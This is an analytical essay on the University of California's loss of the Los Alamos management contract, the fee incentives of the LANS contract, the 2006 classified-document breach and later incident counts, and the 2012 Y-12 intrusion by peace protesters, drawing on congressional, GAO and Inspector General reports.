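Kyle McSlarrow, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, and Linton Brooks, then acting head of NNSA, reviewed the scandal for Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham. Their report appears in full in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Review of the University of California's Management Contract* (2003). Several employees had made fraudulent purchases on laboratory credit cards and had tried to buy a car. The fraud cost the government about $3,000, but UC's auditors found about $320,000 more in poorly documented purchases and excessive staff awards, which the university repaid. Two other employees had apparently used doctored purchase orders to obtain goods worth over $300,000.

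The laboratory also could not find property valued at $1.3 million. That figure exaggerated the loss, because government rules value an old computer at its original price even if it would now sell for less than $50. The most damaging episode came when the laboratory dismissed two of its investigators within days after they took concerns to DOE's Inspector General. McSlarrow and Brooks called the dismissals "incomprehensible".

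UC was slow to react but then replaced much of the laboratory's management. The director resigned, and UC dismissed his principal deputy and transferred, demoted or dismissed 16 other officials.

McSlarrow and Brooks found no evidence that the lax approach to business had spread to security, but they feared it might. Abraham accepted their advice in a memo printed in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003). In it, he blamed UC for "systemic management failures" and asked for business services as good as the laboratory's science, but did not mention the lost hard drives.

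Some members of Congress thought the fraud and the security problems were connected. Peter Deutsch, the senior Democrat on the investigating subcommittee, said its staff had found classified disks missing without an acceptable explanation. He added that the laboratory's controls over its laptops were so poor that the Inspector General doubted it could protect the secrets on them. Bruce Darling, UC's interim vice president for the laboratories, told the regents that month that all classified computers were secure, according to the Daily Bruin (2003). Security also shaped how people saw the fraud. One observer told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the fraud might be the last straw but did not by itself justify taking the contract from UC.

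By 2007 officials were describing the decision differently. In *Testimony of Michael Anastasio* (2007), the laboratory's new director told Congress that DOE had sought bids "in large measure because of past security and safety incidents". The 2004 shutdown, which came between the decision and his testimony, probably influenced his account. The original reasons matter when judging the remedy, because DOE chose competition to fix problems in a business office and only later presented it as a way to improve security.

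### Why UC kept the contract until 2005

McSlarrow and Brooks advised against dismissing UC at once. They thought its corrective measures were working and that an abrupt change would drive out experienced staff. By 8 April, 266 Los Alamos employees had applied to retire that year, compared with 177 retirements in the whole of 2002. They also argued that if UC lost the contract despite a vigorous effort to fix its problems, no future operator in trouble would make a similar effort.

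The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wanted bids immediately. In its *POGO Letter to Energy Secretary Abraham*, POGO warned that Congress and the press would probably have moved on by 2005.

DOE policy already favoured competition unless an operator had performed exceptionally well, so McSlarrow and Brooks did not have to show that a rival would do better than UC. They said inviting bids was "not a repudiation" of the university and urged it to compete, perhaps with a partner experienced in business and project management. They rejected giving science to one contractor and business to another, much as Baker and Hamilton had rejected a separate contractor for security. Abraham also ordered that any new operator keep the existing workforce.

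### The bidding

NNSA published a draft request for proposals on 1 December 2004. It would score bids on eight criteria worth 1,000 points in total, according to *nuke lab contract amnesia attack* (2004). Science and technology was worth 325 points, laboratory operations 175 and key personnel 150. Operations and personnel together were worth as much as science, which fits the report in the Los Angeles Times' *Wanted for Los Alamos* (2004) that management ability would count as much as scientific expertise.

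The criteria listed in the press did not include security. It probably came under operations, where it would have shared 17.5 per cent of the points with other matters. GAO later described security as a key consideration in the competition, and NNSA may have changed the weights in its final request. NNSA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, for advice on judging the science, and told it that others would handle security and operations.

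Critics objected most to the treatment of past performance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, pointed out that past performance carried only 75 points, so years of scandal could lower UC's score by at most 7.5 per cent. The group also complained that the draft followed the existing contract so closely that UC could copy much of its bid from documents it already had. However, the low weight was consistent with DOE's stated wish that a troubled operator should be able to reform and compete.

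The final request for proposals came out on 19 May 2005, with bids due two months later. It offered an annual fee of $59 million to $79 million, compared with the roughly $8 million UC was earning, according to Government Executive's *Energy boosts contractor share at Los Alamos* (2005). In return, the operator would have to accept more risk and set up a new pension plan, according to the Daily Bruin's *Lab proposals requested* (2005).

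UC joined the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms, BWX Technologies and Washington Group, to form LANS. The defence company Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas led the rival team, the Los Alamos Alliance. A board of career civil servants evaluated the bids. DOE missed its deadline of 1 December and awarded the contract to LANS later that month.

DOE did not explain in detail why it preferred LANS, according to Nextgov's *UC/Bechtel to manage Los Alamos* (2005), so outsiders could not tell whether LANS had offered the better plan for protecting secrets or had won on science despite a weaker one. One critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* expected "a continuation of the era of chaos". LANS was also not wholly new, since its first director, Michael Anastasio, came from Livermore, which UC also ran.

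### The old contract and the new one

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) differed from UC's arrangement in several ways:

| | UC | LANS |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The university itself | A company set up only for this contract; its parents guarantee its performance |
| Maximum yearly fee | About $8.7 million | $73.3 million in fiscal years 2007 to 2009, falling to $59.5 million in 2013, plus 2.5 per cent of the cost of work for outside customers |
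| Use of the fee | Supervision costs, a reserve against losses, and laboratory research | Shared among the partners |
| Length | Extended by agreement, without competition | Seven years and four months, plus up to 13 years of award term |

The press figure of $79 million was about right. Work for outside customers was running at roughly $265 million a year in 2006, and 2.5 per cent of that is $6.6 million. Adding this to $73.3 million gives a ceiling of about $80 million.

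The contract's award-term provision let LANS earn extra years as well as money. From fiscal year 2008, each good annual appraisal could extend the contract by one year, up to September 2026. If LANS failed to earn a year four times, the scheme would end. LANS could also lose up to four years it had already earned if it had a serious failure of management or performance. The fee for an extra year could reach 3 per cent of the laboratory's estimated costs, or about $53 million at the 2007 budget. Losing four years would therefore have cost the partners more than $200 million in possible fees, far more than a bad security rating in any one year.

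Fines were small by comparison. After police found classified documents at the home of a subcontractor's employee in October 2006, DOE proposed penalties of $3 million for UC and $300,000 for LANS, according to GAO. UC's penalty was slightly more than the $2.9 million fee it had received in the year of the shutdown. The LANS penalty was about 0.4 per cent of its maximum fee for one year.

NNSA also budgeted $11.8 million for the six-month handover between operators. It agreed to reimburse the parent companies of LANS for supervising it, at an estimated $3.1 million in fiscal year 2007.

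The contract also changed how NNSA meant to supervise the laboratory. NNSA would decide what work it wanted and which requirements applied, and LANS would use its "expertise and ingenuity" to decide how to do the work. LANS could propose replacing a DOE rule with a commercial standard, subject to NNSA's approval. NNSA expected to rely more on LANS's contractor assurance system, its own programme for finding and correcting faults, but kept the right to inspect anything.

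### The case for a profit and the case against

Many of the arguments in Congress supported competition for the contract rather than a for-profit contract. James Greenwood, who chaired the subcommittee, said that sixty years without competition had lulled UC into "irresponsible complacency". John Dingell thought the terms imposed in January 2001 had shown that milder remedies did not work. The record partly supports this view. In September 2002, just as the purchasing scandal was emerging, NNSA declared that UC had met all the special requirements added to its contract, none of which concerned business services.

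A large fee meant that LANS's partners would lose profit if it was cut, an incentive that competition alone could not provide. Cuts to UC's fee fell mostly on research because the university kept no profit. A fee of $70 million could also attract companies with industrial nuclear experience, which the university lacked.

Anastasio told Congress that these companies made LANS "a completely different approach" to management. He answered to a board of six governors from the partner organisations and five independent experts. The partners also sent specialists from other nuclear sites to assess the laboratory and fix weak areas. But none of the board's six original committees dealt solely with security. The board added a committee solely for security only after the breach of October 2006.

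Critics of a for-profit contract feared that the laboratories might lose the benefits of university management. McSlarrow and Brooks received petitions from 2,500 employees at Los Alamos and 3,000 at Livermore who valued the link with UC. The two officials agreed that a university's prestige helped to recruit scientists and that its tradition of peer review kept weapons work rigorous. One senior Los Alamos official told them that the W76 warhead could not have been successfully rechecked without that tradition. Keeping UC as a partner was one way to answer this objection, but it also left part of the old management in place.

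The contract's yearly estimate of $1.83 billion for NNSA and DOE work included the fee, so a larger fee left less for the laboratory unless Congress added money. The new maximum fee was about $65 million a year higher than the old one, an increase equal to roughly a third of what Los Alamos spent on security in 2007. Greg Mello, who ran a watchdog group in Albuquerque, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract* that political power had always drawn bidders to Los Alamos and now there was "big money too".

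### How little of the fee depended on security

NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2008 shows how much of that money rewarded the protection of secrets. The contract fixed 30 per cent of the $73.3 million maximum, and the other 70 per cent, $51.3 million, was award fee. Using the amounts for security and leadership that GAO took from the plan, the whole divides as follows:

| Part of the 2008 fee | Maximum | Share |
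|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $22.0 million | 30% |
| Measured security targets | $1.43 million | 2% |
| Leadership and overall performance, judged by NNSA | $10.3 million | 14% |
| All other award fee | $39.6 million | 54% |

Most of the $1.43 million was for routine compliance. LANS could earn $800,000 by meeting the milestones in its annual security plan, such as holding training, publishing policies and counting nuclear material. It could earn another $400,000 for a construction project to improve the protection of nuclear material, and $200,000 for a satisfactory rating in the field office's yearly survey. The remaining $30,000 was for a plan to modernise security, but NNSA had not told the laboratory what the plan should contain. NNSA separately offered up to $457,000 for drawing up and completing corrective action plans promptly. Including this, the measured rewards came to less than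 4 per cent of the award fee.

GAO objected that the plan paid LANS for following existing rules and offered almost nothing for improving security. A senior NNSA security official agreed that a laboratory could comply with DOE's requirements without having an effective security programme. In the previous year, fiscal 2007, LANS had earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million available for measured security targets, even though one of the most serious breaches in the laboratory's recent history occurred that year, in October 2006.

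### What measured targets leave out

Economists call the general difficulty the multitask problem. Suppose a manager has 100 hours to divide between counting disks, which an overseer can check, and watching how people behave in vaults, which the overseer rarely sees. A bonus for accurate counts raises the manager's reward for counting but not for watching the vaults, so a bigger bonus can produce better counts and worse security. The overseer can reduce this distortion by paying smaller bonuses for the measurable job or by judging the work as a whole.

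The 2007 results are not an example of the multitask problem, although they look like one, because LANS's bonuses came too late to have drawn anyone's attention away from the vault. The employee who took the documents had finished working there by the end of August 2006, and LANS's entire fee was fixed until the 2007 plan began on 1 October. The results do show that NNSA's targets missed something important, which is what makes the multitask problem possible.

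UC's record before 2003 is better evidence. McSlarrow and Brooks found that NNSA had reviewed the laboratory against a list of specific measures, and had rated its management "Excellent" at almost the same time as Abraham announced a systemic failure. UC had concentrated on science, security, the environment and project management, and briefings to its regents never covered business practices. UC kept no profit, so profit cannot explain this, but managers may still attend to whatever their overseers ask about. The laboratory had also long valued science above administration, which could have produced the same neglect.

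At the 2003 hearing, Deutsch complained that business controls were one of 40 objectives and that DOE could not say what share of the fee depended on them. He called the performance plan the only document that deserved attention, "because it is where the money is". Brooks replied that NNSA had left out the percentages on purpose, because he thought the overseers had missed the scandal by scoring each area mechanically.

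The payments for 2007 partly support Brooks. After the breach, NNSA increased the part of the fee that depended on its overall judgement of LANS, then paid only 35 per cent of that part. LANS lost about $6.6 million from it, compared with about $300,000 from the measured security targets. However, a broad judgement gives an operator little guidance beforehand. Only one of the 20 criteria for the $10.3 million in 2008 dealt specifically with security, and field office officials told GAO that they had not yet decided how much weight it would have relative to weapons work.

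## Classified information at Los Alamos after the 2006 change of operator

Los Alamos National Security (LANS) took over the laboratory from the University of California on 1 June 2006. On 17 October, local police searching a trailer for drugs seized three USB drives, one of which held classified documents from the laboratory. The worker who had taken the documents had spent most of her time in the vault while the university was still in charge. Reported security incidents fell by about two-thirds in these years, but that decline also began before LANS took over.

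### The documents in the trailer

The laboratory's director gave Congress a timeline of the case three months later (Anastasio, *Testimony of Michael Anastasio Before House Energy & Commerce Committee* (2007)). The police were investigating another resident of the trailer. Two days after the search, they noticed classified markings on a document on one of the drives and called the laboratory. The FBI took over that day. The next evening its agents searched the trailer and found a tote bag of 228 printed sheets, some also marked as classified.

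The drives and papers belonged to a former employee of a subcontractor. She held a high-level security clearance, and from 31 August 2005 to 31 August 2006 she had scanned and indexed old technical documents in a vault-type room. The FBI examined her workstation and found that someone had plugged in the drive and, the same day, sent a large print job to the vault's printer. It could not determine how many times the drive had been plugged in and removed after that. Anastasio understood that she had told investigators she was behind with her work and took the material home to meet a deadline. The forensic evidence was consistent with her explanation.

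By the time of the search, she had been gone from the vault for nearly seven weeks, and nobody at the laboratory had noticed a loss. Because she had taken copies, a count of the originals would have shown nothing missing.

POGO's director told the same hearing that the drives held over 400 classified documents and that only a chance police visit had exposed the breach (Brian, *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian, before the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*). She also accused NNSA of trying to keep the breach from Congress and the public until POGO heard of it eight days after the raid. She concluded that under the new operator "nothing has really changed at Los Alamos after all".

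That was harsh on LANS, which had run the laboratory for only three of the worker's twelve months in the vault, but LANS did know about weaknesses in security. Anastasio said that during the handover his team had found inconsistent computer security policies, uneven physical security and too little money to finish the move to diskless computing. On his first day he appointed a chief security officer and split up the division responsible for the vault, because it had a history of security and safety problems. He regretted that LANS had not had time to improve computer security enough to prevent the breach.

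### Three failed controls

Anastasio identified three failures. Escorts did not keep the worker within sight and hearing at all times, as they were supposed to. The laboratory had let her reach computer hardware that she did not need for scanning. It had also left USB ports open on computers in classified work areas.

LANS dealt with the ports most thoroughly. Software already blocked many of them, but LANS also physically disabled more than 5,800 USB ports and 1,400 FireWire ports. This made it much harder to copy files onto a pocket drive, but someone could still print a document on the vault's printer and carry it out in a bag unless an escort or a guard stopped them. LANS therefore tightened the rules for escorts and increased searches of people leaving vault-type rooms. GAO also reported that LANS stopped employees from holding secure doors open for one another, so that everyone had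 to swipe a badge.

Anastasio disciplined or took administrative action against 24 employees and ended all subcontracts with the worker's company. DOE's Inspector General had called the worker's actions the root cause. Anastasio agreed but thought the laboratory's computer security rules had also contributed, because they were so complex and confusing that employees struggled to make good decisions quickly. Baker and Hamilton had made a similar complaint about DOE's rules in 2000. The laboratory later traced 76 per cent of its past findings on information and computer security to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls.

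In January 2007 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman asked Linton Brooks to resign as head of NNSA. LANS kept its contract.

### The penalties and the compliance order

In July 2007, DOE proposed penalties of $3 million for UC and $300,000 for LANS, accusing both of serious violations of its rules on classified information and computer security. According to GAO, UC's was the largest civil penalty since DOE's enforcement programme began in 1996. UC no longer ran the laboratory but was still a partner in LANS. The $6.6 million cut to LANS's fee for 2007 was 22 times its proposed penalty.

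The compliance order, by contrast, required LANS to review its protection of classified information and computers, write a single plan for correcting the faults, and check progress every quarter. If LANS failed to comply, it would face the daily penalties described earlier. Bodman wrote in the order that the previous operator had taken some corrective steps but that the October breach showed the problems had continued.

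The plan LANS submitted in September 2007 listed 27 actions to deal with seven critical problems, two of which concerned computers. LANS had to finish the actions by December 2008.

GAO doubted that the order would have a lasting effect. Most of the actions it required were one-off tasks, such as recording that managers had explained their expectations to staff, putting reprimands in personnel files, or rewriting the policy on escorts. Once LANS had completed them, DOE could no longer use the order to penalise it if security worsened again. LANS planned to rely next on its contractor assurance system, but a senior field office official thought the system would take another three or four years to implement fully.

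The order also makes it harder to judge the effect of the change of operator. From July 2007 the laboratory had both a new operator and detailed federal instructions backed by penalties, so either could have caused any later improvement.

### Fewer reported incidents

In January 2008, GAO published a count of 57 reported security incidents at Los Alamos from October 2002 to June 2007 that compromised or might have compromised classified information. DOE put 37 in its most serious category because they involved the confirmed or suspected disclosure of weapons data. Another 9 involved Secret information, and 11 involved Confidential information, the lowest level of classification.

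An incident could fall in the most serious category even if no one had obtained classified information. GAO's examples from that category include the disks that went missing in late 2003, which DOE believed staff had destroyed.

GAO presented the yearly figures in a chart, and Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* gave the numbers. The chart uses federal fiscal years, which begin in October, so UC ran the lab for the first eight months of fiscal 2006.

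| Fiscal year | Operator | Reported incidents | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | UC | 14 | 14 |
| 2004 | UC | 16 | 16 |
| 2005 | UC | 18 | 18 |
| 2006 | UC for eight months, LANS for four | 5 | 5 |
| 2007 (nine months) | LANS | 4 | 5.3 |

Los Alamos had five incidents in fiscal 2006 and four in the first nine months of fiscal 2007, through June. Laboratory officials told GAO that this decline demonstrated progress, but at the same pace a full year would have brought about 5.3 incidents, slightly more than the year before. The numbers are too small for a difference of one or two to mean much.

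The large drop, from 18 incidents to five, came a year earlier and was probably not due to chance. If incidents had continued to occur independently at the 2003 to 2005 average of 16 a year, the chance of five or fewer in a year would have been about 1 in 700.

Most of that drop occurred before LANS took over. The published figures do not give the months of the five incidents in 2006, but even if all five occurred during UC's last eight months, UC's rate for that period was 7.5 a year, less than half the rate for 2005. LANS had between four and nine incidents in its first thirteen months, a rate of 3.7 to 8.3 a year. That range overlaps with the possible rates for UC's last eight months, so LANS may have kept incidents at the lower level without reducing them further.

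The changes made during the 2004 shutdown better fit the timing of the fall in reports. By early 2005 the laboratory had moved its classified disks into central libraries and cut their number by about three-quarters. GAO did not test this explanation and gave no comparable figures for other laboratories, so reports may have fallen across the department for some other reason.

The count also depends on people noticing incidents and reporting them. The trailer case was counted only because of a drug raid. In October 2007 the field office had 13 security staff, which its officials considered enough to cover 15 per cent of the laboratory's facilities. A change in how hard people looked could therefore have raised or lowered the figures. Teams were searching the laboratory for problems at the end of the shutdown, which fell in fiscal 2005, and this may have inflated the peak from which the count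 declined. Employees may later have become less willing to report incidents, after the laboratory had punished colleagues over both the disks and the USB drives. Fear of punishment had evidently not stopped all reporting by 2005, because the count peaked in the year after the 2004 suspensions.

The count also does not reflect the size of an incident. Nine missing disks in 2003 counted as one incident, as did a single disk in 2004 and the trailer case, which involved hundreds of pages and files. The trailer case falls in fiscal 2007, when it was discovered, although the worker had left the vault in fiscal 2006.

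GAO said it was "too soon to tell" whether the decline was more than temporary, because the figures covered a short period. It had not analysed trends, and a spokesman told Government Executive that the work was "not a full-blown audit". The timing of the decline is a stronger reason for doubt, because more years of low counts would not show that LANS had caused it.

### What LANS destroyed and consolidated

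Laboratory officials also pointed to how much less there was to lose. They told GAO that since June 2006 the laboratory had:

- cut its accountable electronic items, the disks and drives it had to track individually, from 87,000 to 4,472
- cut the vaults and vault-type rooms holding classified data from 142 to 114
- destroyed about 1.4 million old classified documents

The first claim gave LANS credit for UC's work. In its June 2008 report, GAO explained that the stock had peaked at 87,000 items in 2003 and that the reductions had begun that year. About 20,000 items remained after the cuts made during the shutdown. If the stock did not grow again before June 2006, UC had removed about 67,000 of the 82,500 items eliminated, or 81 per cent, and LANS at most about 15,500. LANS still did well with the stock it inherited, cutting it by a little over three-quarters, as UC had done with its own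 starting stock.

Dividing incidents by the number of items held gives a rough idea of whether people were also handling each item more carefully:

| Fiscal year | Incidents per year | Accountable items | Incidents per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 87,000 | 1.6 |
| 2005 | 18 | About 20,000 | 9 |
| 2007 | 5.3 | Between about 20,000 and 4,472 | 2.7 to 12 |

On this measure the laboratory did worse in 2007 than in 2003. The published figures do not show how early in 2007 LANS destroyed the items, so the laboratory may have done better or worse that year than in 2005.

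The measure is also poor because many incidents did not involve a tracked disk. The worker's USB drive, for example, was not on any inventory. Measuring incidents per document gives the opposite result. In 2008 the laboratory still had about 9 million classified documents that it did not track individually, and it had destroyed a fairly small share of such documents, so incidents per document fell almost as steeply as incidents overall. In any case, destroying an unneeded disk is worthwhile even if nobody becomes more careful with the rest, because nobody can lose it afterwards.

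It is unclear how much paper LANS destroyed. GAO's January report gives a figure of 1.4 million documents, but its June report gives over 1.6 million pages between April 2007 and February 2008. If the January figure means documents, LANS destroyed about 13 per cent of the original holdings. If it means pages, and a document averaged ten pages, the share was less than 2 per cent. The count of 4,472 electronic items excludes about 6,500 pieces of classified removable media that the laboratory did not have to track individually.

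Other reductions clearly happened under LANS. Between February 2007 and March 2008 the laboratory destroyed nearly 30,000 classified weapon parts, about a third of its stock, by melting them, grinding them into shapes that were no longer secret, or blowing them up. It also moved all its accountable documents, just over 6,000, into one library.

It also built a "super vault-type room", run by security specialists, which soon held 65 per cent of the accountable disks and drives. Staff there scanned and printed classified documents for other parts of the laboratory. This was a sensible response to the October breach, in which a worker had done both jobs without proper supervision.

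Closing old buildings helped much less. Only two of the 77 that LANS closed in fiscal 2007 contained anything classified. One had six vault-type rooms, and the building that replaced it had eleven. Officials told GAO that they had chosen which buildings to close mainly to save on maintenance and had not seriously considered security.

LANS deserves credit for these measures, but it introduced most of them after the October breach and some in response to the compliance order. UC had also made its largest cuts in classified disks under pressure, after the losses of 2003 and 2004.

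### Old faults that stayed open

GAO reported in June 2008 that two long-standing problems had continued after the change of operator. One was the storage of classified weapon parts. Some parts are too large for an approved container, and the laboratory kept many of them in 24 areas that did not meet DOE's normal rules on alarms, guard patrols and similar protection. DOE's independent inspectors criticised this storage in fiscal 2003, when UC ran the laboratory, and again in 2007 and 2008. They doubted both the safeguards and the laboratory's method of assessing the risk.

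The field office had never raised the matter on its own initiative in its yearly surveys. It also oversaw the process for approving such storage at the laboratory, so raising the matter would have meant questioning arrangements made under its own procedure. LANS aimed to eliminate all 24 areas by August 2008, but its detailed plans kept one until early 2009 and four indefinitely, and nearly all the work was at risk of delay. NNSA replied that storage of this kind was also a concern at other weapons sites.

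The laboratory's process for correcting deficiencies was also a problem. DOE required it to find the root cause of each deficiency, assess the risk, and compare the costs and benefits of a remedy. GAO had found in 2003 that the laboratory's plans often did not meet these requirements. Inspectors found some risk assessments missing in fiscal 2007 and weak analysis of causes in 2008. NNSA had offered LANS more than $1 million in fees for completing its corrections on schedule in 2007. LANS missed the target, although the field office saw significant improvement.

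Paying for speed could not solve the whole problem, because a fault can return even after a laboratory completes its plan on time if the laboratory misunderstood the cause. NNSA's security office described a similar pattern at Los Alamos in 2007. After each incident the laboratory had changed its procedures and bought new equipment, and security had improved, but it had not dealt with the underlying causes and incidents continued.

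### From disks to networks

LANS reduced its stock of disks partly by copying their contents onto the laboratory's classified network. Officials acknowledged to GAO that this replaced a physical risk with a computer risk. A senior official said the laboratory minimised the new risk by protecting the network and controlling access to it. GAO's later work on the laboratory's computers casts doubt on that claim.

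In September 2008 GAO reported on the laboratory's unclassified network, which served over 13,000 users. The network held no classified files, but it contained sensitive material such as information on naval nuclear propulsion and employees' personal records. The laboratory required strong proof of identity to log in, but users who had logged in could set up a simple password as another way to reach some sensitive information. The laboratory did not scan the whole network for weaknesses, and its June 2007 risk assessment left out problems that its own tests had found.

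GAO also found that 688 foreign nationals had access to the network in May 2008. Of these, 301 came from countries that DOE considered sensitive, including China, India and Russia, and many of them had permission to connect remotely. GAO did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing, but laboratory and NNSA officials were worried about the numbers, and the laboratory had taken some steps to limit access.

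The laboratory had spent about $51.4 million protecting this network from 2001 to 2007, or roughly $7.3 million a year. Its computer security staff said this was not enough. NNSA officials replied that the laboratory had not properly justified its requests for more funding. Anastasio had also blamed a lack of money for the unfinished move to diskless computing.

GAO examined the classified network in 2009. It recognised some recent improvements but found weaknesses in several critical areas, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security*. The laboratory managed passwords so poorly that a malicious insider might have guessed a colleague's password and used it to reach secret files. Some systems lacked required security settings. Users could also open more files than their jobs required, much as the worker in the vault had access to hardware she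 did not need.

GAO recommended that the laboratory mark the classification level of documents and files on the network and keep a complete inventory of them. The advice implies that the laboratory had no complete list of what was on the network, even after moving so much classified information there from disks that custodians counted every week. NNSA generally agreed with the recommendations.

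## The Y-12 intrusion of July 2012

The security failure at Y-12 in Tennessee involved the fences, alarms and guards around nuclear material, rather than secrets on disks, paper and computers as at Los Alamos. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters cut their way to the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. They did not get inside, but they painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hammered on it before a guard reached them.

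Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Gregory Friedman, the Department of Energy's Inspector General, told Congress that Y-12 was the department's "Fort Knox", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

### From the ridge to the wall

The protesters were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. Accounts differ on whether they cut through three fences or four. The outermost fence, on the ridge above the site, had warning signs but no sensors. The other three surrounded the uranium building and enclosed a zone of sensors and cameras. DOE keeps the exact timings secret, but *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, puts the break-in at around 4:20 a.m.

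The sensors worked at least partly. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off around the building, but did not promptly send anyone to look. When an alarm goes off, someone has to check, by camera or in person, whether an animal or an intruder caused it. At Y-12 this check failed several times in a row.

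The fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. An officer posted inside the building, beside the point of entry, instead used a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA's procedures allowed guards to check alarms with such a camera only if it was locked in position, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and avoid it. The camera showed the protesters, two of whom had already passed through the first fence of the sensor zone and were cutting the next, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass.

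The three cut the last fence, hung banners and crime-scene tape, and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often appeared outside the building at night without warning. NNSA questioned this explanation. The office in charge of plant shifts confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said the guard company helped approve such jobs. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* reports that the guard in the nearest tower first learned of the intruders from the hammering, and could not see who was making the noise because his camera was broken too.

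The first officer to arrive stayed briefly in his vehicle, answering a phone call from a supervisor. He said he had not noticed the protesters until they walked up and surrendered. They offered him bread and read him a statement. He did not draw his weapon or protect it from being seized, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and told him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, but the officer kept looking away towards other parts of the site. The supervisor secured the scene. A lieutenant locked down the whole Protected Area, and guards in armoured vehicles searched for other intruders.

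Supervisors had used mobile phones to dispatch both officers, although site rules required the encrypted radio system. Everyone on a radio channel can hear what is said, and the system records it. Because supervisors used phones, managers had no complete record of the response to study afterwards.

### False alarms and untested equipment

Loretta Sanchez, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons, said Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms a day, according to the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). At 200 a day, guards would have had to check one about every seven minutes. Friedman thought the guards had become "numb" to the alarms. Sanchez blamed the site's operator, B&W Y-12, for neglecting maintenance that would have reduced false alarms.

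One device in the sensor zone also had a feature that would probably have exposed the protesters as soon as they entered. The Inspector General did not publicly identify it. The feature was broken, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew for how long. Their tests checked only whether the device was sending a signal, so it could pass them even when the feature was not working.

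Guards starting a shift did not receive a list of broken equipment. They often discovered that a camera was broken only when an alarm sounded and they tried to use it. Sanchez said some cameras were switched off rather than broken.

Repairs had fallen behind partly because managers had moved maintenance workers onto an $85 million programme to install new security equipment, without hiring more staff. DOE's security inspectors found that NNSA headquarters had recommended cutting alarm technicians when Y-12 had asked for more, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014). In December 2011, NNSA had told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard company then ended nightly patrols of the interior and reduced its roving patrols.

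The building was also easier to approach because NNSA had dropped plans for an additional barrier around it while it was under construction, which finished in 2008. One official said the building was strong enough without the barrier, while others said NNSA had wanted to save money. Similar barriers stood elsewhere in the Protected Area, and the Inspector General thought one around the building would have slowed the protesters or perhaps stopped them.

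The government therefore shares the blame for the repair backlog, but a lack of money does not fully explain why one important camera stayed broken for six months. Y-12 had repaired it by the time the Inspector General issued a report a month after the break-in.

### How substitute measures became permanent

When security equipment broke, Y-12 could use another safeguard, which officials call a compensatory measure, until the equipment was repaired. If the camera used to check an alarm is out of order, for example, an officer goes to look instead.

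Using a substitute for broken equipment makes sense for a day or two, but at Y-12 it removed much of the pressure to make repairs. Neile Miller, NNSA's second most senior official, told the House Armed Services Committee that substitutes were often cheaper for the operator than repairs, and that the operator had too little incentive to fix equipment immediately. A federal official at the site told the Inspector General that some equipment might never be repaired because of the cost, which would make the substitutes permanent.

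The operator's staff also chose a substitute for each fault without considering how the substitutes would work together. For example, if ten cameras along a fence fail and the plan for each is to send the nearest patrol, the patrol can check only one place when alarms sound in three. Managers at Y-12 and federal officials received a daily list of all the broken equipment, but neither group worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

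On 28 July the substitute also failed, because it relied on an officer promptly checking what had set off the alarms and none did. An NNSA security official suspected that guards had become complacent because they dealt with so many substitute measures and false alarms. POGO's sources said that nobody had arranged extra patrols to cover for the broken cameras.

At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, federal officials had to approve substitute measures, but the operator of Y-12 approved its own. Federal staff at Y-12 believed they could not order a repair while a substitute was in place.

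### "Security significant" or "critical"

DOE required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant", a lower priority that allowed repairs to wait, while Pantex rated its cameras "critical".

| | Y-12 before the intrusion | Pantex | Y-12 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of cameras | Security significant | Critical | Critical, from the day after the intrusion |
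| Speed of repair | About six months without repair for one important camera | Very quick, according to DOE's deputy secretary | 6.5 hours on average by March 2013 |

The operator set these priorities, so it could exempt its cameras from the 24-hour rule without breaking it. Even a "critical" rating might not have brought a repair within a day, because NNSA's own policy on security equipment did not specify repair times. A senior manager at B&W Y-12 said that critical items were supposed to be repaired within five to ten days, but later admitted that this was a goal, not a requirement. The Inspector General found no written rule setting that time limit. Still, if Y-12 had rated the camera critical and repaired it within even ten days, the camera would have been working months before the protesters arrived.

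Pantex showed that a weapons plant could repair cameras quickly, though its managers may have done so because they cared more about maintenance, not because of the deadline. NNSA officials said that similar sites also repaired critical equipment in under 24 hours, but the Inspector General did not check this claim. A federal deadline was of little use at Y-12 while the operator could decide which equipment it covered.

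### How serious the breach was

Marsha Blackburn, a congresswoman from Tennessee, put the amount of highly enriched uranium in the building at more than 100 tons, and POGO put it at 300 to 400 metric tons. The protesters reached only the building's exterior and caused about $8,000 of damage. Sanchez called the building "extremely robust", unlike an older one nearby.

Other judgements were harsher. Michael Turner, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee hearing, ranked the failure alongside the Air Force's unauthorised shipment of nuclear weapons to a base in Louisiana in 2007. An unnamed senior DOE official told POGO that the Y-12 failure was the "worst disaster in the history of the bomb program". DOE's security inspectors called it "a fundamental failure of the security system".

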